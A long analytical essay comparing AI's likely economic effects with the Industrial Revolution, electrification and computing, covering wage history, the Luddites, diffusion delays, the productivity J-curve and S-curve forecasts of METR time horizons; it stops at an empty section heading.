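The two price measures diverged because British exports such as cotton cloth became cheaper much faster than the things workers bought. From 1770 to 1840, output per worker rose by 43.9%. Wages rose by 27.1% measured against the cost of living, but by 39.8% measured against the price of output. Crafts therefore finds that labour's share of national income rose slightly between 1800 and 1840, from 55.8% to 59.2%, while Allen finds that it fell from 55.8% to 49%. Profits took a larger share than in 1770, but in Crafts's account almost all of the increase came from landowners, whose rents fell from 21.8% of national income to 12.5%.

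So workers could keep their share of the nation's income and still see little improvement in their living standards. The same could happen with AI if it made software and legal advice very cheap while rent, food and childcare stayed expensive. Economists who track only labour's share of income would miss this.

Crafts also compares workers' modest gains with what would have happened in an earlier century. Population growth rose from 0.36% a year before 1770 to 1.13% a year between 1770 and 1820. The pre-industrial economy could sustain growth of just under 0.5% a year without wages falling, and Crafts calculates that in that economy the extra people would have cut real wages by about a quarter. Wages instead rose by 11.6% over those fifty years, which he considers a good outcome. A weaver in 1820 would probably have disagreed, but this is the right comparison for judging what the new technology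 achieved.

All these series average over people with very different experiences. Feinstein's covers the earnings of manual workers, and Allen raises it by a constant 14% to include salaried and self-employed people. Women who spun yarn at home are much harder to find in wage records. The historian Benjamin Schneider calculates that hand-spinning employed nearly one in six women and children, about 8% of the whole population, before machines eliminated it in little more than fifty years. Many of the women found only seasonal farm work, and some found none. A family could lose much of its income this way even if the father's recorded wage never changed.

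### How people use the pause to argue about AI

Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, base their warning about AI on the handloom weavers. Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* (2025) retells their argument. Spinning machines made yarn cheap, which at first created plenty of work for people weaving at home. Then came power looms, which could each outproduce 10 to 20 handweavers and created few factory jobs. Handloom weavers' pay fell from 240 pence a week in 1806 to under 100 in 1820. The economist David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour, but in 1821 he added a chapter to his main book admitting that it could.

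Power looms probably don't explain the whole collapse in handloom weavers' pay. By Crafts's figures, the number of weavers rose from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820 and dropped to 43,000 only by 1850, so most of the fall in pay came while the trade was very crowded. MIT Stone Center's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026) nevertheless gives the power loom as the cause, and concludes that technology raises wages only when it creates new tasks or new demand and workers have enough power to claim a share of the gains.

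Economists call the loss of tasks to machines the displacement effect, and the creation of new tasks for people the reinstatement effect. Kishtainy writes in the International Monetary Fund's magazine (*A New Industrial Revolution?*, 2025) that reinstatement became stronger only in the later nineteenth century. But some was already happening. Lower-middle-class families, which included clerks and shopkeepers, grew from 8.6% of all families in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846, according to estimates by Allen that Crafts cites. People who had lost their old jobs did not necessarily get these new ones.

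The press now presents the pause as fact. Fortune (2026) reported that British workers' pay stagnated for more than 50 years, without mentioning any rival estimate. The phrase "Engels' pause" has also spread in China, where 东方财富网's *AI时代别让“恩格斯停顿”重演* (2026) reports on an October seminar about preventing one in the age of AI.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that promotes innovation, criticised this use of history in its December 2025 report *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*. It cites research showing that material gains were larger after 1820 and that labour's share of income hardly changed between 1820 and 1870. It also attributes some of the hardship to war debts and bad harvests, and notes that productivity grew too slowly for anyone to gain much.

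ITIF is right that the pause is contested, but it uses the evidence selectively. Gains after 1820 do not answer a claim about the decades before. ITIF follows Crafts on slow growth but leaves out his finding that the purchasing power of wages still lagged behind output. It puts labour productivity growth at about 0.8% a year by 1860, but Crafts's figure for 1830 to 1860 is 0.92%. His range of 0.6 to 0.8% is for total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra workers and capital do not explain. ITIF also treats Engels's politics as a reason for doubt, though the modern claim rests on Allen's data. And if there was little growth to share, early machines did not enrich workers quickly either, so slow growth gives little support to optimism about AI.

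In a 2026 Financial Times column, *Why are we still arguing about the industrial revolution?*, Sarah O'Connor sees little reason to expect wages to behave today as they did during the Industrial Revolution, even if historians could agree on how they behaved. She calls the data patchy and unreliable, and points out that Britain then had no universal suffrage, legal trade unions or modern welfare state. She also follows the historian E. P. Thompson in arguing that many of the period's bitterest conflicts were about things that wage data don't record, such as hours, child labour and independence.

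Her objection to the data applies equally to optimists and pessimists. Her point about institutions helps the pessimists more than she allows, because Acemoglu and Johnson also believe that voting rights and bargaining power determine who gains, and they treat the early nineteenth century as an example of what happens without them. Korinek told Knowable Magazine that AGI, which he describes as able to do any cognitive task, could leave people few economic roles of their own. In that case, the wage recovery after 1840 would be a poor guide, because it required jobs for people to move into.

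### The Luddites

Between 1811 and 1816, bands of English textile workers called Luddites broke machines at night. Writers on AI now use them to predict how far people will resist AI. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* argues that the Luddites lost because they were few. Britain had up to a million textile workers, but never more than a few thousand active Luddites. Many were skilled men who had served seven-year apprenticeships. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers against them and made machine-breaking punishable by death, while most of the public looked forward to cheaper cloth.

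Transformer predicts that opposition to AI will end the same way, but says the result could differ because AI threatens lawyers, writers and accountants. They are far more numerous than skilled textile workers were and have much more influence over politics and the press.

The modern use of "Luddite" as an insult also oversimplifies the history. In Nottinghamshire, the Luddites mostly attacked stocking frames, a type of machine that was already more than two hundred years old. They complained that employers were using it to cut pay and make shoddy goods with untrained workers. Machine-breakers sometimes succeeded. In the Captain Swing riots of 1830 to 1832, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines that had taken away their winter work. Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, who wrote the best-known history of the riots, judged them the most successful case of machine-breaking, because farmers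 did not bring the machines back on the old scale.

Resistance to AI has so far been quieter. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI*, reports a theory from Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo that AI is squeezing wages without reducing the number of jobs. If Slok is right, the dispute over AI is more like the one in Nottinghamshire, which was about pay and the use of machines, than a fight against mass unemployment.

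### Why Britain?

Historians still disagree about why people in Britain invented and adopted the machines of the Industrial Revolution when others did not, as King notes in *The best books on Industrial Revolution*, an interview with the economic historian Sheilagh Ogilvie. People who expect AI to repeat the Industrial Revolution often assume that the inventions caused it, which leaves this question unanswered.

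Allen argues that Britain industrialised first because its labour was expensive. Wages in eighteenth-century Britain were high by international standards and coal was cheap, so a machine that saved labour but used a lot of coal and capital could pay for itself there while losing money in France or India. In *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market* (2021), he argues that rising wages led to labour-saving technology. For example, mechanical spinning created so much demand for weavers that their weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 in 1805, which he argues made it worthwhile to develop the power loom. By 1830 it had fallen back to 75 pence.

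Some historians now dispute the evidence for high wages. Judy Stephenson found that London building workers received 20 to 30% less than the standard series shows, because contractors kept part of the recorded rate. Humphries and Schneider found that hand-spinners earned very little, which weakens the case that spinning machines were a response to expensive labour. If Allen is right that high wages encouraged mechanisation, AI should spread first where wages are high compared with the cost of running it, and developers would target expensive professions such as programming for the same reason that inventors targeted weaving. That incentive would weaken if AI drove those wages down.

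Joel Mokyr, another economic historian, gives more weight to knowledge. He argues that scientists, engineers and craftsmen in eighteenth-century Europe increasingly tested what worked and shared the results. Earlier bursts of invention had petered out, but this time each advance made others easier. Patents give his account some support. Half of the most important British patents from 1702 to 1841 had been granted by 1794, but half of all patents in that period came after 1823, which suggests that a long period of small improvements followed the famous breakthroughs. However, engineers built steam engines for decades without a good theory of how they worked, which is a difficulty for Mokyr's argument.

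On Mokyr's account, AI would matter most as a tool of discovery, like the microscope to which Baily and colleagues compare it, and much less as a way to make office work cheaper. For growth to stay higher, AI would have to keep producing useful knowledge, and people would have to be able to test and apply it. Forecasters who expect AI to speed up AI research make a much stronger version of this claim.

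A third group of scholars emphasises institutions. The economists Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in 1989 that Parliament's victory over the Crown in 1688 made property and lending more secure, which encouraged investment. On this view, countries with equally good AI could grow at very different rates, depending on their courts, regulators and politics. Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on laws and organisations fits this argument well.

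The Netherlands is a problem for any explanation that relies on institutions alone. Wrigley notes that 34% of the Dutch lived in towns of at least 5,000 people in 1700, compared with 27.5% of the English a century later. The Dutch also had highly productive farms, a representative government and strong finance, yet their economy stagnated in the eighteenth century. They lacked Britain's cheap coal, which fits Allen's account, but they also differed from Britain in size and military power, and no one can test the effect of each difference separately.

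### A single case

The best argument for using the Industrial Revolution is that it is the only well-documented case of a lasting rise in the growth rate of an economy that was not catching up with richer ones. Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues estimate in *English Economic Growth* that English income per head grew only 0.20% a year between 1270 and 1700. After 1830, British output per worker grew at close to 1% a year, and it grew faster still in the mid-twentieth century. Mokyr (2021) calls the change the greatest watershed in economic history since farming began. But the higher rate has not always held. Crafts notes that British output per hour rose only 2% between the end of 2007 and the end of 2018, or about 0.2% a year.

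In *The Past and Future of Work*, Schneider and Vipond (2023) argue that the Industrial Revolution may be the only real precedent for AI. Inventors then set out to replace human muscle and dexterity on a scale not seen since, and AI developers now hope to do the same with thinking. Historians can also follow the whole process, from the first job losses to the later recovery, which nobody can yet do for computers. Schneider and Vipond add that an economist in 1750 with excellent data and modern statistical methods could not have predicted the next hundred years. This is a fair warning to sceptics who treat the last fifty years as the limit of what is possible, but it doesn't show that another break from past trends is coming. An economist who predicted slow growth in 1350, 1450, 1550 or 1650 would have been right.

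Nobody can separate the causes of the Industrial Revolution using a single case, Britain, where high wages, cheap coal, shared knowledge and a strong Parliament all came together. Historians also still disagree about whether British growth broke with the past or continued an older acceleration. The later industrialisation of Germany, the United States and Japan adds less evidence than it seems to, because those countries could import British machines and copy British methods instead of starting from nothing.

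## Does the slow spread of steam, electricity and computers predict a slow spread of AI?

Steam added almost nothing to British productivity before 1830, some sixty years after James Watt patented his improved engine. Many economists think such delays are normal for general-purpose technologies. These technologies are widely useful, start with much room for improvement, and work best in combination with other new technologies (Crafts 2003, *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*).

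People who expect AI to spread slowly argue that a new technology does little for a firm until the firm has bought suitable equipment, trained its staff and reorganised its work. This takes years, because the old equipment still works and nobody knows the best new arrangement until somebody has tried it. National productivity rises only after a large part of the economy has made these changes, which took decades for steam and electricity. Proponents of this view conclude that AI, as a general-purpose technology, will also take decades to produce its gains. That follows only if AI shares the causes of the earlier delays, and those causes differed between steam, electricity and computers.

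### Electric motors in American factories

Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) is the best-known version of the argument. By then, companies had spent heavily on computers for years while productivity growth stayed weak, and the economist Robert Solow had joked in 1987 that "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". David replied that an observer in 1900 could have said the same about electricity. Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but in 1899 only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. The motors' share passed 50% in 1919 and reached nearly 80% in 1929.

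In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long iron shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. The first owners to buy electric motors mostly kept this layout and used each motor to turn the shaft for a group of machines. This saved some energy but changed little else. The large gains came from giving every machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, move materials through faster, and change one department without stopping the whole plant. Without heavy overhead shafts, they could also build lighter, single-storey factories.

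*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) gives sensible reasons why electricity took so long to raise productivity in manufacturing. Owners had little to gain from scrapping factories that still ran well, and the real price of electricity from regional utilities fell sharply only after 1914–17. When owners did build new plants in the 1920s, total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by more than 5% a year, after three decades of less than 1%. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main branches, which suggests a common cause.

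David and his co-author, the economic historian Gavin Wright, attribute the productivity gains of the 1920s to labor and investment conditions as well as electricity. The First World War and the immigration laws of 1921 and 1924 ended mass immigration from Europe. After 1920, industrial workers' hourly pay was 50 to 70% higher relative to general prices than ten years earlier, so employers hired more carefully and tried to keep their workers. The 1920s were also a good time to invest. The forty-year delay therefore resulted partly from American politics and the business cycle, and the same motors might have raised productivity earlier or later in another country.

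### Steam and computers

Crafts measured the contributions of the three technologies in the same way, by growth accounting. For steam, the sum is roughly:

contribution to growth = (steam capital's share of national income × growth of steam capital per worker) + (steam's share of output × growth of productivity in supplying steam power)

Steam contributed little to the British economy at first because little steam power was in use. In 1830 Britain had about 160,000 horsepower of steam, which made up about 1.5% of its capital stock, and steam had only just caught up with water power. Even in 1870, mines and cotton mills used almost half of all steam power. Crafts cites the economic historian Nick von Tunzelmann's estimate that British national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1% lower without Watt's invention.

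Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a general purpose technology*, puts steam's peak effect on growth about a century after Watt's invention, and explains the delay mainly by the state of the engines. Watt's design ran at low pressure and burned a lot of coal, so water power was cheaper for most users for a long time. Textile mills could not profitably switch to high pressure until the 1840s, when engineers had a suitable boiler. Engines before Watt's needed about fifteen times as much coal for the same power as the best engines of the early twentieth century. Steam is therefore poor evidence that a good technology must wait decades for organisations to adapt, because steam engines were not yet very good for most of the delay.

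Electricity fits the argument about reorganisation much better. In *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, Crafts (2001) calculates that electrical equipment and cheaper power by themselves added only about 0.3 percentage points a year to American growth in the 1920s. He then adds David and Wright's finding, from a comparison of industries, that giving machines their own motors raised manufacturing productivity growth by 2.4 points a year. Manufacturing made up about 30% of the economy, so this adds some 0.7 points to national growth. On these figures, about 70% of electricity's contribution came from redesigning factories.

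Computers raised growth more quickly than steam did. By the same accounting, computers, software and telecommunications equipment added about 0.7 points a year to American growth from 1974 to the mid-1990s, and more than twice that in the late 1990s. Steam never added as much as 0.7 points a year in any period. Part of the gap exists because economists adjust computer prices for quality and cannot do so for steam engines, but Crafts thinks this accounts for only about 0.2 points. He thinks the real paradox was that economists expected so much from computers so soon.

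The length of the delays depends heavily on the starting event. The first delay in the table runs from the event writers usually choose, and the second from an earlier event they could have chosen.

| Technology | Large gains | Usual start | Delay | Earlier start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam (Britain) | From about 1850 | Watt's patent, 1769 | 80 years | Newcomen's engine, 1712 | 140 years |
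| Electricity (US) | 1920s | Edison's power station, 1882 | 40 years | Practical dynamos, 1870s | 50 years |
| Computers (US) | From about 1995 | Microprocessor, 1971 | 25 years | First American commercial computer, 1951 | 45 years |

A forecaster can read the first set of delays as a trend towards faster gains, and Kishtainy infers from computing that AI may bring gains sooner than earlier technologies did. But three cases are weak evidence of a trend, and AI has no obvious starting date. A forty-year delay would have ended in 1996 if counted from 1956, when researchers named the field. It would end in 2052 if counted from 2012, when neural networks suddenly improved at recognising images, and in 2062 if counted from the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

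### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson gave another reason for early disappointment in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). When a firm reorganises around a new technology, its staff spend time on new procedures, training and software. National statistics mostly leave out these investments.

Suppose a company has 100 employees who each produce one unit a year. For one year, 20 of them redesign the company's work instead. Sales fall to 80 units and measured productivity falls by 20%, although the company now has a redesign that took labor worth 20 units. The next year all 100 produce again, and they make 115 units. Measured productivity rises by 44%. The real gain is much smaller, because output is only 15 units above the starting point and part of that is the return on the 20 units invested. Productivity growth looks too low at first and too high later,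 so measured productivity dips before it rises, like the letter J.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors applied their model to the United States and found large effects for software and smaller ones for computer hardware. After correcting for unmeasured investment, they estimated that total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level. This is evidence for the mechanism in computing, mostly from before businesses used AI widely.

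Forecasters can easily misuse the idea, because productivity falls in the same way whether the 20 employees are building something valuable or wasting a year. Anyone who explains weak productivity figures as the bottom of a J therefore needs separate evidence that firms are investing in reorganisation and that the early investors are doing better. Without that evidence, the theory can be used to explain any disappointing figure, and optimists can keep predicting a boom indefinitely.

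### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor build their forecast on this history. They split the path from laboratory to economy into four stages: invention of new methods, development of products, adoption by individual people and firms, and wider diffusion that changes organisations, norms and laws. They argue that each stage has its own speed limit. They conclude from David's account of the dynamo that factories had to experiment to find the right job designs, hiring and training.

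Their evidence from AI itself includes a list, from their earlier work, of about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individual people will do, such as commit a crime or make an insurance claim. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old, partly for safety. The health-software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew. This evidence suggests that AI spreads slowly where mistakes are dangerous, but all of it concerns older kinds of AI.

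For work in general, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on a survey from August 2024, in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI but used it for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. They put the resulting rise in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875%. The sum behind this is simple:

productivity gain ≈ share of working hours in which people use AI × gain in those hours

The range implies that AI raised productivity by 25% in the hours when it was used, saving about a fifth of the time. The history of electricity is a guide to how fast the share of hours worked with AI can grow, but a much weaker guide to the gain in each hour, which depends on what AI can do. If AI had taken over 3.5% of working hours completely, it would have raised productivity by about 3.6%, four times the top of the range, without being used in any more hours.

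*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* corrects one part of Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier account. They had dismissed the feeling that AI was arriving unusually fast as a bias people have about any change they are living through. They now accept that the feeling has a real basis. Home users of the internet in the 1990s had to wait for cheaper computers and faster connections, and they learned while they waited. A new AI feature reaches everyone at once, so people must keep deciding whether to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor think this has made diffusion only slightly faster, because habits and organisations still change slowly. They note that nearly a year after OpenAI first offered models that reason at length, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users were using them on any given day.

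In May 2026 they accepted that AI agents can work on some kinds of tasks for very long periods with little or no human help. But they kept their forecast, which had never depended on AI's abilities stalling.

### Is there a class of general-purpose technologies?

The argument assumes that steam, electricity, computers and AI belong to one class, general purpose technologies (GPTs). In *Does Economic History Need GPTs?* (2008), the economic historian Alexander Field doubted that this class is usable. The criteria are loose, and economists who apply them get very different lists. David and Wright use the term themselves but share some of this worry. They cite one list that includes the waterwheel, railways, lasers, the internet and the factory system, and a proposal to add chemical engineering. They doubt that history has been long enough for so many separate revolutions.

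A forecaster who starts from railways would expect much shorter delays for AI than one who starts from the dynamo, and the label "general-purpose technology" does not settle which comparison to use. Britain's first major railway opened in 1830, and by 1855 the capital invested in railways equalled 30% of a year's national output. Crafts finds that their largest contribution to growth came relatively quickly. Railway companies were building a new network and had no old factories to redesign.

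Field has also questioned the timing of the American surge. He found that productivity across the economy grew even faster between 1929 and 1941 than in the 1920s, although factories had largely finished switching to electric power by then. If he is right, the electric motor explains less of the period's growth than the simple story implies.

### Are newer technologies spreading faster?

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries had adopted a technology on average 45 years after its invention. Countries adopted newer technologies sooner after their invention, a pattern that goes back two centuries and so predates computers.

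Comin and Hobijn measured how long a technology takes to reach a country. Their average includes many poor countries that were waiting for inventions made elsewhere, and a shorter wait in Kenya does not mean that an American firm will reorganise faster. In later work, Comin and Martí Mestieri found that poor countries had been catching up in how soon they adopted technologies but falling further behind in how much they used them.

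AI has produced the same disagreement. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, based on a series of American surveys, finds that workers took up generative AI as fast as they had the personal computer, counting from the first mass-market product. Overall adoption was faster than that of the personal computer or the internet. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, also concludes in *After the ChatGPT Moment* that AI has spread faster than most technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that chatbots are nearly free, whereas personal computers were expensive, and that many people who use chatbots do so very little. In the American surveys, 23% of employed people had used generative AI for work in the previous week and 9% used it every working day.

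### Where AI differs

Crafts (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, finds that the delay was long for steam and electricity but shorter for computing. A University of Sussex summary, *AI's emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers*, gives his three reasons for such delays. Engineers improve a new technology only gradually, its price falls gradually, and organisations take time to change.

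The first two reasons are much weaker for AI. Steam engines took about 80 years to become good enough for most uses, while AI models have improved greatly within a year. Users already own the phones, computers and internet connections they need, and the AI companies pay for the data centres. Offices have no equivalent of the iron shafts and multi-storey buildings that factory owners were reluctant to scrap.

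AI might also speed up changes in organisation. Unlike a dynamo, which could not redesign the factory around it, an AI agent can write the software that connects it to a company's records, or draft new procedures. Narayanan and Kapoor name several things that would still slow these changes: much of what an organisation knows is not written down, customers may refuse to share their data, and professional rules require a person to take responsibility. American air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. As of 2025, OpenAI was sending its own engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to help them use its products, so adopting AI still took human help.

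In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) objects to forecasts based on what AI can do now, mainly Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise economic output by about 0.7% in total over ten years. Acemoglu reached this figure by multiplying estimates that AI could affect 20% of tasks, that automation would be worth the cost in 23% of those, and that it would save about 15% on each task automated. Erdil accepts the result as reasonable for a slightly better version of today's AI, but not for what AI will be able to do in ten years. He notes that a 2016 table of AI's abilities by the AI researcher Andrew Ng did not mention programming, mathematics or answering questions.

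### Use, ability and economic effect in late 2026

More than a billion people use AI four years after the release of ChatGPT, while electric light had reached 3% of American homes 17 years after Edison's power station opened. The slow spread of electricity therefore did not predict how quickly AI would gain users. Use inside firms has grown more slowly. In mid-2025 about 9% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. That figure is too old to reflect the use of agents in late 2026, and it counts a firm with one AI user the same as a firm that has rebuilt its work around AI.

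AI's ability to do paid work has grown much faster than historical analogies or sceptics would have suggested. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents whole freelance projects that clients had paid for and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for its newest model. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 warning that the tasks easiest to test are the least like real professional work applies less to this index because it uses real projects.

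AI should face few organisational barriers in freelance work, because the client has already described the job and is used to sending it to a stranger. If AI still does little of this work in two or three years, that would be strong evidence for slow diffusion. If AI quickly takes over most of the work, the history of the dynamo could still apply to hospitals and government offices, but not to freelancing.

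Employment figures so far look ordinary. The American unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, while payrolls fell by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the roughly 1.7 million people US employers lay off or discharge in a typical month. The count is rough, since companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and it leaves out jobs they never advertised. Goldman also estimates that data-centre construction employs 319,000 more people than the earlier trend implied, which hides some of the losses elsewhere.

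Narayanan and Kapoor noted in May 2026 that economic growth had been average and that employment and wages were rising even in jobs that seemed easy to automate. Hiring has since stalled, which could be an early effect of AI or an ordinary slowdown. Productivity data would help distinguish the two. If output keeps growing 2% a year while total hours stay flat, output per hour must also grow 2% a year, faster than the US average in the 2010s. If output growth falls along with hiring, that would suggest weak demand instead.

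None of this evidence yet shows which side is right. Factories had barely begun to use electricity four years after Edison's power station opened, so the dynamo analogy implies that AI would have only a small economic effect in 2026. Many people who expect a rapid transformation would also predict a small effect, since they think that agents good enough to cause the transformation have only just appeared.

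The analogy does not apply to some uses of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out that an attacker can use a new AI model without waiting for an organisation to adopt it. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given ability. The slow electrification of factories is therefore no reason to expect AI-assisted cyberattacks to spread slowly.

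## Can a forecaster tell when a rising trend will flatten?

The dynamo analogy concerns how fast people put AI to use. To predict how fast AI's abilities will grow, forecasters mostly extend a curve. Few of them think any curve can rise forever, so they argue about when it will flatten. Fitting an S-curve to past data gives both a ceiling and a date for the flattening, but neither is very reliable if the data come only from the early part of the curve.

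### Why early data cannot fix the ceiling

A logistic curve has three unknowns: its ceiling K, its growth rate r, and the date t0 of its inflection point. Its height at time t is

height = K ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

Long before the inflection point, the exponential term under the division sign is huge, and the 1 beside it hardly matters. The height is then very nearly

height ≈ K × e^(r(t − t0)) = (K × e^(−r × t0)) × e^(r × t)

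Well before its inflection point, a logistic curve is approximately exponential. The ceiling K and the inflection time t0 affect this early growth only through a single combined number. Early data can pin down that number and the growth rate, but cannot separate K from t0. Doubling the ceiling and moving the inflection point later by one doubling time gives almost exactly the same early curve.

Suppose an AI system has a time horizon of one hour, and the horizon doubles every four months. The inflection point falls at about the date when continued exponential growth would have reached the ceiling. A ceiling of 100 hours is 6.6 doublings away, which puts the inflection point 27 months ahead, while a ceiling of 10,000 hours is 13.3 doublings away and puts it 53 months ahead.

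| Months from now | Ceiling of 100 hours | Ceiling of 10,000 hours | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7.5 hours | 8.0 hours | 8 hours |
| 24 | 39 hours | 64 hours | 64 hours |
| 36 | 84 hours | 487 hours | 512 hours |
| 48 | 98 hours | 2,906 hours | 4,096 hours |

After a year, the two curves' horizons differ by about 7%, even though their ceilings differ by a factor of 100. Real measurements are much less precise. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. With an interval that wide, a forecaster could not tell 39 hours from 64, which are the horizons on the two curves three months before the lower one reaches its inflection point.

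Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, show that the problem is worse for S-curves, or sigmoids, in general. On a logistic curve, growth starts to slow immediately, though only slightly at first, so a forecaster with perfect measurements could in principle work out the ceiling. Many real processes give no such early warning. Sandberg and colleagues construct a curve that grows at a constant percentage rate until it reaches half its ceiling, and only then begins to slow. Even infinitely many perfect measurements from before that point would give no information about where the curve levels off.

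Enthusiasts buy a new product first and cautious people much later, so if the two groups behave differently, early sales carry no information about the final total. In a simulation of two epidemics, each with two groups of people who differed in immunity and incubation time, the case counts matched for 18 days and then diverged sharply. Something similar could happen with AI if its growth depends on an input, such as electricity or training data, that is plentiful until it suddenly runs short.

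### Oil wells and epidemics

Forecasters have often predicted plateaus that did not happen. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that American oil output would peak around 1970 and world output between 1985 and 2000. American output did peak in 1970, though shale drilling later raised it above that peak. World output kept rising, and Sandberg and colleagues found that papers kept predicting an imminent peak. Oil should be an easy case, because the data are plentiful and everyone agrees that the amount in the ground is finite.

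Forecasts of Covid-19 failed faster. A peer-reviewed paper of July 2020 predicted that the pandemic would peak in late October that year and infect 14.12 million people in total. By September 2021 there had already been at least ten times that many cases. Sandberg and colleagues attribute some of the error to government failures and to later waves that the models left out, but the forecasts were too low too consistently for that to be the whole explanation.

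Sandberg and colleagues find that logistic curves fitted to a rising trend tend to put the inflection point close to the date of the fit and the ceiling at about twice the current level. Each tendency implies the other, because a logistic curve is at exactly half its ceiling at the inflection point. They suggest treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound on the real one. Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil, has proposed a similar correction, in which the forecaster fits the curve several times with different weights on the data and keeps the highest ceiling.

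Sandberg and colleagues took five slightly noisy points from the lower part of a logistic curve with a true ceiling of 1, estimated the ceiling, and repeated this 500 times. The average estimate was 0.88 when they also had to estimate the growth rate, and 1.04 when they knew it in advance. The test makes the method look better than it is, because they assumed beforehand that the ceiling lay between 0 and 2, a range centred on the right answer, which is an advantage nobody forecasting AI has.

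Forecasters who fit S-curves too early will usually expect a plateau too soon, but this does not justify extending an exponential instead. A trend with a ceiling also grows exponentially until it starts to bend, so years of steady exponential growth are not evidence that the ceiling is far away.

### A plateau dated 6 June 2025

The best test case in AI is METR's time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025). They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the models' horizons against their release dates and found a doubling time of seven months. The fit was very close, with an R² of 0.98 (1 is a perfect fit). They predicted that within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month.

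The chart became very influential. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that the team behind *AI 2027* called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. Kwa and colleagues had also considered an S-curve, but it put the inflection point far in the future.

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) reached the opposite result. They fitted an S-curve to METR's estimates of the time horizons of 15 models, each the best of its time, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1 Codex Max (November 2025). The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published the paper in February 2026.

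They also offered an explanation for why growth had looked exponential. They treat a model's ability as the product of two technologies:

horizon = constant × base ability × (1 + weight × reasoning ability)

Base ability comes mostly from training larger models on more data. Reasoning ability comes from training a model to work through a problem at length before answering, which OpenAI introduced commercially with its o1 models in September 2024. Each follows its own S-curve. By the paper's estimates, base ability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and reasoning would pass its own on 6 June 2026. Rapid gains in reasoning had therefore hidden a slowdown in base ability, and once reasoning slowed too, progress would level off without another breakthrough of the same size.

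Ge and colleagues compared five curves by their mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between the curve and the measured horizons. The square root of this error is easier to interpret because it is in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Square root |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27.37 | 5 minutes |
| Two-part model with S-curves | 203.69 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 minutes |
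| Two-part model with flexible curves | 511.80 | 23 minutes |
| Two-part model with exponentials | 2,874.67 | 54 minutes |

The single S-curve fits best by a wide margin, but largely because the comparison uses squared errors in minutes, which give nearly all the weight to the newest models. GPT-5 had a horizon of 137 minutes, so missing it by 10% adds 188 to the total. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, so a curve that gave it no ability at all would add only 16. METR had fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, so a 10% error counted the same for every model. The S-curve therefore describes one year of progress very well, but the five years before it had little effect on the fit.

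Ge and colleagues concede that the errors can't be compared fairly, because they estimated the curves in different ways. They also acknowledge that their two-part model has more parameters than METR's and that they tested every curve on the same data they used to fit it. They had no independent evidence that the effects of the two technologies multiply. They consider both a plateau and continued exponential growth plausible.

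### What happened to the plateau

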